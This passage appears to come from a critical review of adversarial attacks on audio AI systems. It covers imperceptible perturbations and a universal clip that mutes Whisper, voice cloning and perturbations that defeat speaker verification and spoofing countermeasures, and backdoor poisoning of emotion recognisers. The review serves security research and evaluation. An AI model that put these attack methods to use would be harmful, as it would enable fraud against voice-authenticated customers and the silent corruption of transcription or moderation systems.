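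Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from a public collection and targeted ten incorrect transcriptions for each. Every attack produced the target transcription exactly. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 dB below the recording's, or about 3% of its peak amplitude, and 95% of cases fell between 15 and 45 dB below. At 15 dB, the perturbation's peak is nearly a fifth of the recording's, which a listener would probably notice. Each example took about an hour to generate on one graphics card, or a few minutes when generated in batches.

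How loud the perturbation had to be also depended on the target transcription, rising by about 0.1 dB for each extra character. A perturbation averaging 20 dB below the music could make DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music as a spoken phrase. Erasing speech took the quietest perturbations, and one more than 45 dB below the recording could make DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase as silence.

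Carlini and Wagner used the same recogniser to test the accumulation argument. A single large step of the fast gradient sign method lowered the loss faster at first than a move towards a known adversarial example, but it soon stopped helping and never produced the chosen phrase. The method did work when any wrong transcript was acceptable. They blamed the highly nonlinear feature extraction and recurrent layers, and concluded that linearity "does not hold" for audio. That seems slightly too strong, because a linear approximation is good enough near the original recording to predict that errors will be easy to cause. It fails over the longer distance needed to reach a particular sentence.

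Gong and Poellabauer had run into a different problem with recurrent networks, which process a recording in order and carry a memory forward. The gradient for early sounds is a product of many factors, mostly below one, so it shrinks towards zero. For one recording it was close to zero over the first 60,000 samples, and the attack could alter only the end. They instead computed the perturbation on a similar network without the recurrent layers. Their tasks have one answer per recording, whereas a transcriber produces output throughout, so the gradient passes back through fewer steps. This may be why Carlini and Wagner could attack a recurrent recogniser directly.

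### Hiding the perturbation under louder sounds

Carlini and Wagner limited the perturbation's peak, which is only loosely related to what people hear, because loud sounds mask quieter ones. MP3 compression uses a model of this masking to discard sounds that listeners wouldn't notice. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used the same model to find where they could add sound. They calculated how much the original recording would mask at each moment and in each frequency band, then scaled the gradient so that the perturbation grew mainly where the recording would hide it.

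They also chose where in the recording to hide the target phrase, using an alignment program to match its sounds to the stretches of the recording that already resembled them most. Without the hearing thresholds, the recogniser got only 1.4% of the target's words wrong, but the noise was obvious. With the thresholds, the error rose to 64%. Adding the alignment step lowered it to 36% and reduced the audible noise.

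Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, a recogniser that is not end-to-end. Its neural network estimates the likelihood of speech sounds, and a separate search through a graph of pronunciations and word sequences finds the text. The researchers built the feature extraction into the network so that they could compute gradients with respect to the sound wave, and chose targets for the network's output that the search would turn into the words they wanted. The weakness is therefore not limited to end-to-end systems, though a single network takes less work to attack.

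The headline success rate of 98% needs some care because it comes from 100 speech recordings, with up to 5,000 steps each and a setting that let the perturbation exceed the hearing thresholds by up to 40 dB. At the strictest setting, with 1,000 steps and a different test set, the word error rate for the target was 129% on speech, so most of those attacks must have failed. Music was easier to attack, with 91 of 100 attempts succeeding at the strictest setting with up to 5,000 steps.

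Twenty-two listeners transcribed a mixture of original and altered recordings in a soundproofed room. Their error rates were 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, and none of them noticed a hidden command. In a second test, 27 listeners rated the sound quality of several versions of the same clips. They usually scored the original higher than the altered ones, so the noise was often audible, though they could compare the versions directly and a victim could not.

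### A sound that silences Whisper

These early attacks needed a new calculation for every recording, and they targeted recognisers that few people still use. Whisper is a better test of current practice because developers have built it into many products. OpenAI trained its multilingual versions on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech and published the weights. Whisper writes its transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and some tokens are instructions that never appear in the text, including one that marks the end of the transcript.

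In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for a sound that would make the model produce the end marker first. The sound had to be universal, meaning the same clip would work before any recording. They adjusted a 0.64-second clip to raise the probability of the end marker across a whole set of recordings of English sentences read aloud. They capped the clip's amplitude at 0.02, well below typical speech. To a listener, it would probably sound like a short burst of static.

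They made a separate clip for each of eight versions of Whisper and tried it on about 2,900 unseen recordings from the same collection of audiobooks. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts came out empty. Random noise of the same length had no effect. On talks, television programmes and volunteers' recordings, which the clips had not been tuned on, 92.4% to 100% of the transcripts were empty. The recordings that still produced text were mostly long. For the medium-sized multilingual model, they averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for those with empty transcripts, and the clip still cut their transcripts to an average of 25 words.

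The clips were less effective when Raina and colleagues had Whisper translate into English instead of transcribing. The table gives the percentage of recordings with empty output.

| Multilingual model | English transcription | French to English | German to English | Russian to English | Korean to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.6 | 99.9 | 94.6 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| Base | 99.5 | 73.1 | 70.0 | 34.1 | 7.9 |
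| Small | 98.7 | 53.4 | 59.1 | 39.2 | 65.7 |
| Medium | 97.8 | 10.5 | 50.7 | 21.7 | 15.5 |

Raina and colleagues see two trends here: the attack succeeds less against larger models and for languages further from English. The first trend is fairly clear, but the second is weak, since Korean was the easiest language to attack on the small model. The clips were tuned only for transcription, so the low numbers show how well they transfer to translation rather than how well clips tuned for translation would work.

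Larger and multilingual models also resisted the attack better when the clip had to be shorter or quieter. Raina and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data are harder to fool with one universal sound. The results don't include Whisper large, where this would matter most. The smaller models may be more vulnerable to less audible clips than they first appeared, because *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) found settings that made the clip less audible while keeping most of its effect.

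Sounds can imitate other instructions besides the end marker. *Controlling Whisper* (2024) also describes clips intended to make the model translate speech when its operator had asked for a transcript. The clips came in three strengths. The weakest had the same length and amplitude limit as the muting clip, while the strongest lasted 5.12 seconds with an amplitude limit of 2.0. If samples run from −1 to 1, as is usual, a limit of 2.0 does not restrict the clip, so the strongest version would not be hidden from listeners.

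Two years earlier, *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) had found a related weakness in the step where multilingual Whisper detects which language is being spoken. A perturbation 45 dB below the speech, optimised for only 30 steps, made the medium model misidentify the language and badly degraded its transcripts. Word error rates passed 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in the training data, and rose by 16 to 60 percentage points for well-represented languages such as English and Italian. Whisper seems to be both less accurate and easier to attack for speakers of less common languages.

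### Are better recognisers harder to fool?

Whisper copes well with background noise but is still vulnerable to adversarial attack. Olivier and Raj tested this on 75 recordings. An untargeted attack at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, where the added noise has a ten-thousandth of the power of the speech, raised the word error rate of the largest Whisper model from 1.6% to 34.1%. Random noise did about as much damage (32.6%) only when it was as powerful as the speech itself.

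A recogniser similar in design to Whisper, but trained on about 1,000 hours of audiobooks, got 89% of words wrong under loud random noise. The multilingual Whisper model nearest to it in size got 52% wrong. Under attack at 40 dB, the two got 63% and 62% wrong, and Whisper's English-only version got 54% wrong. Training on hundreds of times more data made Whisper much more resistant to noise but only slightly more resistant to attack.

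Larger Whisper models withstood the same attack better. The smallest multilingual model had an error rate of 96%, nearly three times that of the largest. But the largest still got about a third of the words wrong, which makes a transcript useless for most purposes.

The results for targeted attacks are less clear. Olivier and Raj tried to make each model transcribe 17 recordings as one fixed command, and succeeded with between 53% and 100% of them, depending on the model. The multilingual models were generally harder to attack. But each recording accounts for about six percentage points, so the difference between the medium multilingual model (65%) and the large one (82%) is only three recordings. The reported noise levels are also inconsistent with the paper's definition of success, which requires a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB. Successful attacks on the large model averaged 26.6 dB,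 so some of them must have used louder noise than the definition allows.

Earlier in 2022, the same researchers compared seven recognisers of different designs in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022). The targeted attack always succeeded, at 32 to 40 dB, against the newer designs, which were Transformers and several versions of wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns from unlabelled speech before being trained to transcribe. Against older recurrent networks, it succeeded in 66% and 91% of cases and needed much louder noise, at 14 and 23 dB. The untargeted attack ranked the two kinds the other way round, with the Transformers more resistant, so the comparison does not clearly show that progress has made recognisers easier to attack.

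Olivier and Raj could not explain the contradiction. For some of their other results, they suggest that a deep network may have gradients that are hard to use, so it would look robust until someone tried a better attack algorithm. This could also explain why the recurrent networks resisted targeted attacks, given the vanishing gradients that Gong and Poellabauer described, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

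In a broader benchmark, the ranking of models also depended on the test. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested several popular recognisers under 114 difficult conditions, including echo, accents, special effects and white-box attacks. Whisper was the most robust on average, ahead of Canary, a more recent model from NVIDIA. Against attacks alone, the models that handled ordinary noise best were mediocre, Canary and its sister model Parakeet were highly vulnerable, and wav2vec 2.0 was the most robust. These attacks were untargeted, whereas a targeted attack in 2022 had succeeded every time against the same design. Accuracy on clean speech, resistance to noise and resistance to each kind of attack are evidently separate properties, so a buyer can't infer one from another.

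Developers also have a practical reason to skip adversarial testing. Shah and colleagues published most of their altered recordings, but they had to leave out the attacks because these must be computed separately for each model. Developers can therefore download recordings to test a new recogniser against noise, but they need expertise and computing time to test it against attacks.

### White-box results from 2026

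The most thorough recent test of targeted attacks is in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, a paper about a defence by Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026). They trained four kinds of recogniser, including Whisper and one built on wav2vec 2.0, each in three versions that differ only in the number format used for arithmetic. They attacked each version with 100 adversarial examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method, using 4,000 optimisation steps, and 100 made with psychoacoustic masking. Each recording had its own target sentence.

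Ten of the 12 versions transcribed every target exactly. One of the other two missed one sentence in each set, and the other, a version of Whisper, missed eight. The attack succeeded against Whisper much more often than Olivier and Raj reported in 2022 for most of its multilingual models. The setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but Pizarro and colleagues ran twice as many steps, and the earlier attacks may have failed partly because they stopped too soon.

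The same experiment shows that these examples are fragile. A computer can run a recogniser with 32-bit numbers or with either of two 16-bit formats, and ordinary speech gives nearly the same transcript in all three. When Pizarro and colleagues built an attack on Whisper in the 32-bit format and ran it in one of the 16-bit formats, 72% of the sentences no longer matched the target. Most of those transcripts were far from the target, with a word error rate of 79%. For the recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0, the same change caused only 28% of the sentences to miss the target, with a word error rate of 6%. Changing the format doesn't reliably stop attacks, because an attacker who expects it can optimise for all the formats at once. But the result shows that full access to the model has to include details that its owner may not consider part of the model.

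Untargeted attacks are also still effective. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several published attacks on an unprotected copy of Whisper small. Its word error rate on clean English audiobooks was 4.75%. A standard iterative attack raised it to 61%, and two iterative variants of the fast gradient sign method raised it to 78% and 79%. The muting clip raised it to 99.5%, close to the 100% that an empty transcript scores because every word is missing. On a version of the model that they had adapted to Mandarin, the clip made 94% of the characters wrong.

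The muting attack was two years old by then, but it still worked because the published weights of Whisper small don't change. Anyone who runs the original file is still vulnerable. A company can fix a flaw in a service it hosts, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Nearly all these white-box tests use old models, such as wav2vec 2.0 (2020), HuBERT (2021) and Whisper (2022). Zhang and colleagues did attack newer recognisers with public weights, such as Qwen3-ASR, but they did so without using the weights, to test transfer. Their results therefore don't show how well those recognisers would resist an attacker who used the weights. Attack methods for speech recognition are mature and can no longer be called neglected, but that description fits the testing of new models rather better.

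### What full access assumes

White-box attacks are useful for finding flaws in a recogniser, because a successful one proves that a recording can be altered so that the model transcribes something other than what people hear. But they are a poor way to certify that a recogniser is safe, because a better algorithm may later succeed where one has failed.

Whether an outsider could use the flaw depends on where the recogniser runs. Raina and colleagues and Olivier and Raj both give the example of a platform that transcribes uploaded recordings to find hate speech. If the platform runs an unmodified public copy of Whisper, anyone can download the same weights, take their time preparing a file and upload it without playing it through a loudspeaker. The muting clip doesn't have to be remade for each recording. A real attacker could therefore do nearly everything a laboratory attacker can, if they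 can find out which version the platform runs.

Few other targets are so convenient to attack. A company may adapt the model to its own recordings, use a closed model or clean up the sound before transcribing it. Raina and colleagues found that a muting clip is unlikely to work on a version of Whisper it was not made for, although they could make one clip for several versions together. Attacks built on other kinds of recogniser may have little or no effect on Whisper. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), four such attacks left Whisper small's error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of normal.

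Playing the sound aloud further reduces an attack's effectiveness, even when the attacker has the model's weights. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, used 11.5 hours of computing on one masked recording and played it ten times from a portable speaker to a laptop. The recogniser produced the chosen sentence four times, and the perturbation was still audible as noise.

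## Voice authentication attacked in the laboratory

A speech recogniser can output any sentence, but a speaker verification system can only accept or reject a caller's claimed identity. An attacker who wants to get into somebody else's account must be accepted, so Lan and colleagues class every attack on such a system as targeted.

### How the system decides

Developers train a network on many speakers until it can turn a stretch of speech into a voice embedding, a list of numbers that depends mainly on who is speaking and much less on the words. At enrolment, a customer records a few samples and the system stores their embedding, $e$. When somebody later claims to be that customer, the system computes a new embedding, $v$, and measures how similar the two are. A common measure is the cosine similarity:

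$$s = \frac{e \cdot v}{\|e\| \, \|v\|}$$

The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The system accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold the operator chose.

In an invented example, ten genuine customers score 0.82, 0.79, 0.75, 0.71, 0.68, 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.49 and 0.42. Ten impostors, speaking in their own voices, score 0.55, 0.46, 0.38, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.03.

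| Threshold | Customers rejected | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.47 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.40 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Lowering the threshold lets in more customers and more impostors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of customers rejected equals the share of impostors accepted. Here it is 10%. Researchers like it because it describes a system in one number, and lower is better. A bank would probably choose a higher threshold to keep out more impostors, and accept that it would also reject more customers.

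The comparison doesn't establish that a living person is speaking. Some systems require a fixed phrase, which an attacker can record and replay. Requiring a new phrase each time stops a simple replay, but an attacker can make a cloned voice say any phrase. Developers therefore add a countermeasure, which gives each recording a second score for how likely it is to be live speech. The caller has to pass both checks. The countermeasure's equal error rate measures how often it confuses real and fake speech. The countermeasure doesn't protect against an impostor who speaks in their own voice, because that speech is live.

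### Perturbations

Perturbations work very well against speaker verification if the attacker has the model and can submit a file. In a 2018 experiment that Kamel and colleagues review, the fast gradient sign method raised the share of impostors accepted by an end-to-end system from 4.88% to 94.63%. In another, from 2021, changing audio samples by at most 0.001, on a scale from −1 to 1, reduced a speaker recogniser's accuracy almost to zero.

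An attacker without access to the model can use its scores instead, if the system returns them. FakeBob, an attack from 2021, estimates the gradient by making small random changes to a recording and measuring how the score changes. It succeeded in over 90% of attempts against an older type of recogniser. But it needed thousands of queries for each recording, which an operator could notice or prevent by limiting the number of queries.

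Two attacks from 2025 each reuse a single perturbation. TimbreAdv's perturbation works across speakers and sentences, and it fooled the target 95.1% of the time when the audio was supplied as a file and 50% when it was played over the air. The other attack is white-box and targets systems that require a passphrase. When an attacker said the wrong phrase, the perturbation still got them accepted more than half the time, without using any of the victim's enrolment recordings.

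Outside researchers now struggle to check such results on commercial products. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) presents another attack that uses only scores. By early 2025, large providers such as Microsoft Azure and Amazon had restricted access to their services, so the team asked two smaller vendors for permission to test their products, but didn't get it. The team instead used public models from Alibaba and NVIDIA, and expects the attack to work on commercial systems because they use similar networks. That is plausible for the network itself, but a product may also hide its scores or run a countermeasure, and the experiment cannot show how much either would help.

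### Cloned voices

Before cloning tools existed, impersonating someone's voice took talent and barely worked. Kamel and colleagues report that professional impersonators hired for a 2013 study raised the false acceptance rate only from 9.03% to 11.61%. Two years later, another team used a commercial voice-morphing tool to clone voices from a few minutes of speech, and the systems they tested accepted 80–90% of the clones.

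In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with current tools. They trained three free voice-cloning programs on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers in a public collection. GPT-SoVITS and Bert-VITS2 turn text into speech, while RVC converts one person's speech into another person's voice. The attacker in this test knows nothing about the verification model and never queries it.

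Hong and colleagues trained the verification model themselves on more than a million clips of celebrities, using a popular design called ECAPA-TDNN. They set its threshold so that it would accept only one ordinary impostor in 10,000.

| Cloning program | Average similarity to the real speaker | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | 0.679 | 82.7% |
| GPT-SoVITS | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| RVC | 0.558 | 43.1% |

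Two real recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the better clones score in the same range as genuine customers. A threshold high enough to stop most of these clones would also lock out many genuine customers. The strict setting gives little protection against clones because it accounts only for impostors who speak in their own voices.

Hong and colleagues measured these rates on a verification model they trained themselves, not on any bank's system. Their abstract mentions "commercial speaker verification systems", but they report no results for any other system. They also write that the cloning models learned from "very small samples", but 20 minutes of speech is a lot to collect from somebody who rarely speaks in public. GPT-SoVITS can work with half a minute to two minutes of speech, but the experiment doesn't show how often such a clone would pass verification.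 The verification model had also learned mostly from English speakers, which may have made it worse at telling Mandarin speakers apart.

A countermeasure trained on output from the same programs would have caught nearly all of these clones. Hong and colleagues trained one that combines a large multilingual speech model with a detector called AASIST, and its equal error rate on new speakers was 0.83%. They then tested it on 157 real clips and 169 fakes from eight synthesisers absent from its training data. The equal error rate rose to 24.84%, which means it misclassified about 39 of the real clips and 42 of the fakes.

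Some of that rise may come from the recordings rather than the synthesisers. Background noise 10 dB below the speech raised the detector's equal error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, although training on noisier data brought it down to 2.55%. Changing the language did much less harm, with error rates of 3.48% and 4.59% on two English test sets.

The share of clones that get through depends heavily on the countermeasure. If 82.7% of clones pass the verification model and the countermeasure misses 0.83% of them, fewer than one clone in 100 gets past both. If the countermeasure misses 24.84%, about one in five gets past both, and the system also rejects about a quarter of its real customers as fakes. This rough calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently and that unfamiliar clones resemble their targets as closely as those from Bert-VITS2.

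### Attacks that also fool the countermeasure

An attacker who expects a countermeasure can add a perturbation to the clone. If $z$ is the cloned recording and $\eta$ the perturbation, the attacker looks for the $\eta$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{speaker}}(z+\eta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{live}}(z+\eta)$$

Here $L_{\text{speaker}}$ is large when the recording doesn't match the customer's voice, and $L_{\text{live}}$ is large when the countermeasure classifies it as fake. The constant $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The attack succeeds only if both scores pass their thresholds, but a change that removes traces of synthesis may also make the voice less like the customer's.

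An attacker with full access to the countermeasure can easily fool it. Kamel and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which faint perturbations raised the error rates of countermeasures to 85–95%. They compare this to random guessing, but it is worse, because a coin toss would be wrong only half the time.

Attackers have also succeeded without that access. In 2025, Kamel and colleagues developed an attack that alters parts of a cloned voice that people can't hear. It got past a verification model and a countermeasure together 82% of the time. They acknowledge that compression or a telephone line might remove those parts of the signal, which is a serious limitation for an attack on telephone banking.

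Another 2025 attack, SiFMimicEvader, trains a stand-in for the target detector and perturbs the clone until it fools the stand-in. More than 90% of the perturbed clones then fooled the target detectors, AASIST and RawNet2. Both designs are several years old, and the success rate depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the target.

One unusual attack in the survey uses no electronics. In 2023 researchers worked out the dimensions of plastic pipe that would shift the resonances of an attacker's voice towards those of a chosen victim. Speaking through the pipe worked 60% of the time against systems that accept any phrase, as long as the two people had similar natural pitch. A countermeasure that looks for traces of synthesis would find none, because the speech is live.

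### Which attack is the bigger threat?

Kamel and colleagues rank threats to voice authentication by how practical they are. Their comparison considers feasibility (how easily someone could carry out the attack), physical robustness (how well it survives being played aloud), and stealth (how hard it is for a listener to notice).

| Attack | Knowledge needed | Feasibility | Physical robustness | Stealth |
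|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | White-box or partial | Low | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Perturbations | White-box | Low | Very low | High |
| Cloned voices | None | High | Moderate | Low |
| Perturbed clones | White-box or partial | Moderate | Low | Moderate |

They give two main reasons for ranking cloned voices above perturbations. Perturbations often succeed more than 95% of the time when submitted as audio files, but they usually require access to the model's internals, which banks don't publish. Playback also destroys them. A clone needs only recordings of the victim, and it reproduces broad features of the voice, which survive a loudspeaker and a microphone.

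The strongest attacks do need white-box access, but several others in the same survey do not. FakeBob needed only the target system's scores. QFA2SR, a 2023 attack, needed no queries to the target because it built its perturbations on a set of substitute models. It succeeded up to 89.3% of the time against commercial services that included Microsoft Azure. Preparing the substitute models took a lot of computing, so low feasibility is still a fair rating for an ordinary criminal, though less so for a well-funded one.

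The ranking is weakest on physical robustness. Kamel and colleagues argue that a timing error of less than a millisecond can ruin a perturbation. That would matter if the attacker played the perturbation separately over live speech, but the two stay aligned when they are in one file. In their own tables, perturbation attacks succeeded over the air 50% to 85% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with "very low". They report no over-the-air success rate for ordinary clones, and they note that Hong and colleagues did little to test the effects of a physical channel. Clones may well be more robust, but Kamel and colleagues support that claim mostly with argument rather than measurements.

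The low stealth rating for cloned voices is also doubtful. Kamel and colleagues write in their abstract that such voices routinely fool human listeners. Listeners in the 2015 experiment recognised only about half of the fakes, and an automated telephone line may have no human listener at all.

Cloned voices still rank as the top threat, mainly because they are cheap and quick to make. Hong and colleagues report that cloning a voice with the commercial service ElevenLabs costs about 73 cents, and that training GPT-SoVITS takes about ten minutes. An attack that works half the time and needs no expertise is more dangerous to most customers than one that works 95% of the time but requires access to the bank's model.

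### A decade of public contests

Researchers have run the ASVspoof series of public contests since 2015. The organisers release real and fake speech, teams build countermeasures, and every system undergoes the same hidden test. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) traces the series from the 2015 round, which covered synthetic and converted voices, to the 2019 round, which also included replay.

| Round | Fakes tested | Perturbations included |
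|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Synthetic and converted voices | No |
| 2017 | Replayed recordings | No |
| 2019 | Synthetic, converted and replayed speech, with the first fakes from neural networks | No |
| 2021 | The same kinds, with effects of transmission and compression | No |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Synthetic and converted voices, with and without adversarial filters | Yes, in 7 of 16 test attacks |

The latest round was much harder than the earlier ones. It used audiobook recordings by thousands of volunteers, whereas earlier rounds used about 100 speakers recorded in a sound-absorbing room (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, *ASVspoof 5*, 2024). Contributors of fake speech could also test it against stand-in verification models and countermeasures, then improve it before the contest.

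The organisers also passed some fakes through two adversarial filters, Malafide and Malacopula. Each filter reshapes every recording in the same way, so the attacker doesn't need a new calculation for each sentence. Malafide is designed to fool the countermeasure, while Malacopula is designed to increase the verification model's measure of similarity between a clone and the victim's voice.

None of the test attacks appeared in the training data. The two baseline countermeasures, RawNet2 and AASIST, had equal error rates of 36.04% and 29.12%. The organisers suggest that rougher recordings and better fakes caused these high rates. The contributors had also been checking their fakes against stand-ins for those two designs, which probably raised the rates too. The best team using only the contest's data reached 8.61%, and the best team that could start from a large pre-trained speech model reached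 2.59%.

The filters made detection harder. In their fuller evaluation, *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) found that the Malafide filter substantially worsened results on one cloned voice for teams restricted to the contest's data. Pre-trained models greatly reduced the difference, and the fake that teams using them found hardest to detect was an unfiltered clone from YourTTS, a free program. The filters still cause problems for some newer designs. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes a single model that checks both identity and liveness, and six of the seven filtered attacks were among those that caused it the most errors.

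By November 2026, the contest's test set was close to solved. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) presents a commercial detector with an equal error rate of 0.14% on all 680,774 recordings. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 attacks, including the attacks that used either filter. However, the filters were two years old, and nobody had tuned them against this detector. The result therefore shows resistance to known perturbations but is weak evidence of resistance to an adaptive attack.

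Systems that did well on one data set have also done worse on others. Wang and colleagues invited the top five teams among those allowed to use pre-trained models to run their systems on samples from other data sets, and four accepted. The four systems had equal error rates of 3.3% to 4.3% on a sample from ASVspoof 5, but 10.4% to 26.6% on samples from the 2015, 2019 and 2021 rounds, and 6.9% to 14.7% on internet recordings of celebrities and politicians.

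The 2015 fakes are crude by current standards, so more convincing clones can't explain those failures. The systems had evidently learned features of the ASVspoof 5 recordings as well as signs of fakery. Broader training helps but does not solve the problem. When the organisers trained one countermeasure on seven combinations of data, the best combination still had an average error rate of 11% over 14 test sets, ranging from under 2% to nearly 26%.

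A system with a low equal error rate can still be useless as delivered, because researchers find the best threshold after seeing the answers, while an operator has to set it beforehand. The contest's preset threshold was about −0.64, which only works for scores that can be negative. The winning system with a pre-trained model scored every recording between 0 and 1, so it would have accepted every fake at that threshold. Converting the scores is simple and fixes this, but several leading teams hadn't done it.

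ASVspoof 5 also has gaps that matter for voice authentication. It uses only English and leaves out replay attacks, and its telephone scenario sends fakes directly into the line without a loudspeaker. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes that the contest is harder to reproduce because its attack methods are partly undisclosed.

### Do cloned voices count?

Whether researchers have neglected adversarial risk in voice authentication depends on what the term covers. If it covers only perturbations, the complaint of neglect was fair for a long time. Gong and Poellabauer made that complaint in 2018, and the field's main contest didn't include perturbations until 2024. Even then, the contest used ready-made filters, and nobody attacked the teams' systems directly. Individual researchers had already published many perturbation attacks, so the neglect was mostly in how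 the field tested its defences.

If adversarial risk includes any sound used to mislead the system, it has not lacked attention. Researchers have held contests on fake voices since 2015, and 53 teams took part in the latest. This broader definition is more useful to a bank, which loses the same amount of money whether the voice is a clone or a perturbed recording. It also draws attention to the attack that is easiest to carry out.

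Some kinds of fake speech are still little studied. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Edited Audio*, call research on recordings with only a few altered words "modest at best". These recordings are mostly the victim's real voice, which helps them pass a speaker check. Detectors trained only on fully synthetic speech do much worse on them, but training on recordings with short fake passages works for both.

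Fakes are also becoming harder to define. Some phone and internet services may compress speech with neural networks, which leave traces similar to those of a voice synthesiser, so a countermeasure could reject a real customer because of the compression. Zhang and colleagues argue that whether an edit is harmful depends on consent and on what the listener relies on, and a detector can't determine either from the sound.

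## Emotion recognition, sound detection and noise removal under attack

Many audio systems do tasks other than transcribing speech or checking identity, such as recognizing emotion, detecting sounds and removing noise. Researchers have attacked quite a few of these systems and nearly always succeeded. But they have run only a handful of experiments on most of these tasks, so a flaw in one experiment matters more than it would in speech recognition.

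### Emotion and other paralinguistic tasks

Gong and Poellabauer used IEMOCAP, a collection of about 10,000 emotional utterances by ten speakers, for three tasks: telling men from women, sad speech from angry speech, and four speakers from one another. They attacked WaveRNN, which predicted a label directly from the sound wave. Its early layers processed each 40-millisecond frame separately, and a recurrent layer then processed the results in order.

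The gradient vanishes in WaveRNN's recurrent layer, so an attack on WaveRNN itself could alter only the end of a recording. A type of recurrent layer designed to retain information for longer did not help. The substitute, WaveCNN, kept the early layers but joined the results for all the frames and passed them through convolutional layers. These apply the same small filters along the whole recording, so the gradient does not pass through a long chain of steps where it could fade. WaveCNN was about as accurate as WaveRNN on clean speech.

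They then computed perturbations on WaveCNN, applying the fast gradient sign method twice, and tried them on both networks.

| Task | Size of change | WaveRNN errors, before and after | WaveCNN errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 0.020 | 12%, 31% | 12%, 25% |
| Sad or angry | 0.015 | 16%, 48% | 15%, 42.5% |
| Which of four speakers | 0.032 | 31%, 62% | 29%, 44% |

Gong and Poellabauer treat 50% as the highest possible error rate for a two-way task and 75% for a four-way task, but these are the error rates of guessing. An attacker with full control over a two-way classifier would make it wrong every time. The results therefore show that the perturbation made the networks much less informative, but they don't show that the attacker could choose the networks' answers.

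The perturbations also did more damage to WaveRNN than to the network they were computed on, which is odd because transfer usually weakens an attack. WaveRNN's error rate barely changed under small perturbations and then rose suddenly. Perhaps WaveRNN handles any noise of that strength badly. Testing it with random noise of equal strength would have settled this, but the paper reports that comparison only for human listeners.

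Ten people listened to five altered clips each. They identified the emotion every time and the gender 98% of the time, and they judged all the clips to be natural speech. The perturbation was audible, but it sounded like ordinary noise. Its size in this test was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.04 on the more common scale from −1 to 1. This is twice the limit for the clip that muted Whisper.

Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024) later tested more attacks on emotion recognition in *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*. They trained one network design separately on German, Italian and English recordings by actors. Each version chose between five emotions and correctly classified 87% to 91% of clean test clips. Those figures are probably too high, because the same actors, and apparently altered copies of the same clips, were in both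 the training and test data.

They ran seven untargeted attacks, five of them white-box. The most effective, which changes the most influential points of the input one after another, cut accuracy to between 1% and 2%. Guessing among five emotions would be right about 20% of the time, so this attack did much more than mask the speech. The other four white-box attacks left accuracy at 5% to 15%. One black-box attack, which needs only the model's final answer, cut accuracy to 5% on German, 8% on Italian and 20% on English. The other black-box attack altered only a few points of the input and left accuracy between 32% and 55%.

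Facchinetti and colleagues suggest that English may be the most vulnerable of the three languages and Italian the most resistant. Average accuracy under the white-box attacks was between 6% and 7% for all three, and the collections differed in size, number of actors and choice of emotions, so there is little reason to attribute the remaining differences to language.

All these attacks altered the spectrogram rather than the sound wave. A spectrogram is a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment, and an attacker would have to turn the altered one back into sound. When Facchinetti and colleagues did this, listeners could usually notice the change because the volume dropped. The conversion probably caused the drop, since the best attack had changed the average point in the spectrogram by only about 0.003 standard deviations, which could hardly make a recording quieter.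 Gong and Poellabauer had warned about this problem. When they converted speech to a common set of features and back without any attack, listeners judged only 6% of the clips to be natural. The 2024 results are good evidence that the network is fragile, but weaker evidence that anyone could make an inconspicuous recording that exploits it.

Poisoned training data is a more recent worry. Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, added a trigger, a snippet of synthetic speech, to training recordings and relabelled those recordings as angry. They tested four pre-trained speech models in Arabic, French, Mandarin and English. The poisoned models were still accurate on ordinary recordings, losing 2.4 percentage points on average, but the trigger made them label 38% to 100% of test recordings as angry.

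Those success rates come from models trained on data that was 60% poisoned, although the abstract describes the poisoning ratios as low. On the English data, the most easily poisoned model passed 80% success when about 40% of the data was poisoned. Few outsiders could supply that much of a company's training set. The success rate also counts recordings that were already angry, which inflates it most for Arabic, where the model had only three emotions to choose from. Huang and colleagues call the trigger imperceptible but report no listening test, and the trigger lasts a tenth as long as the average recording.

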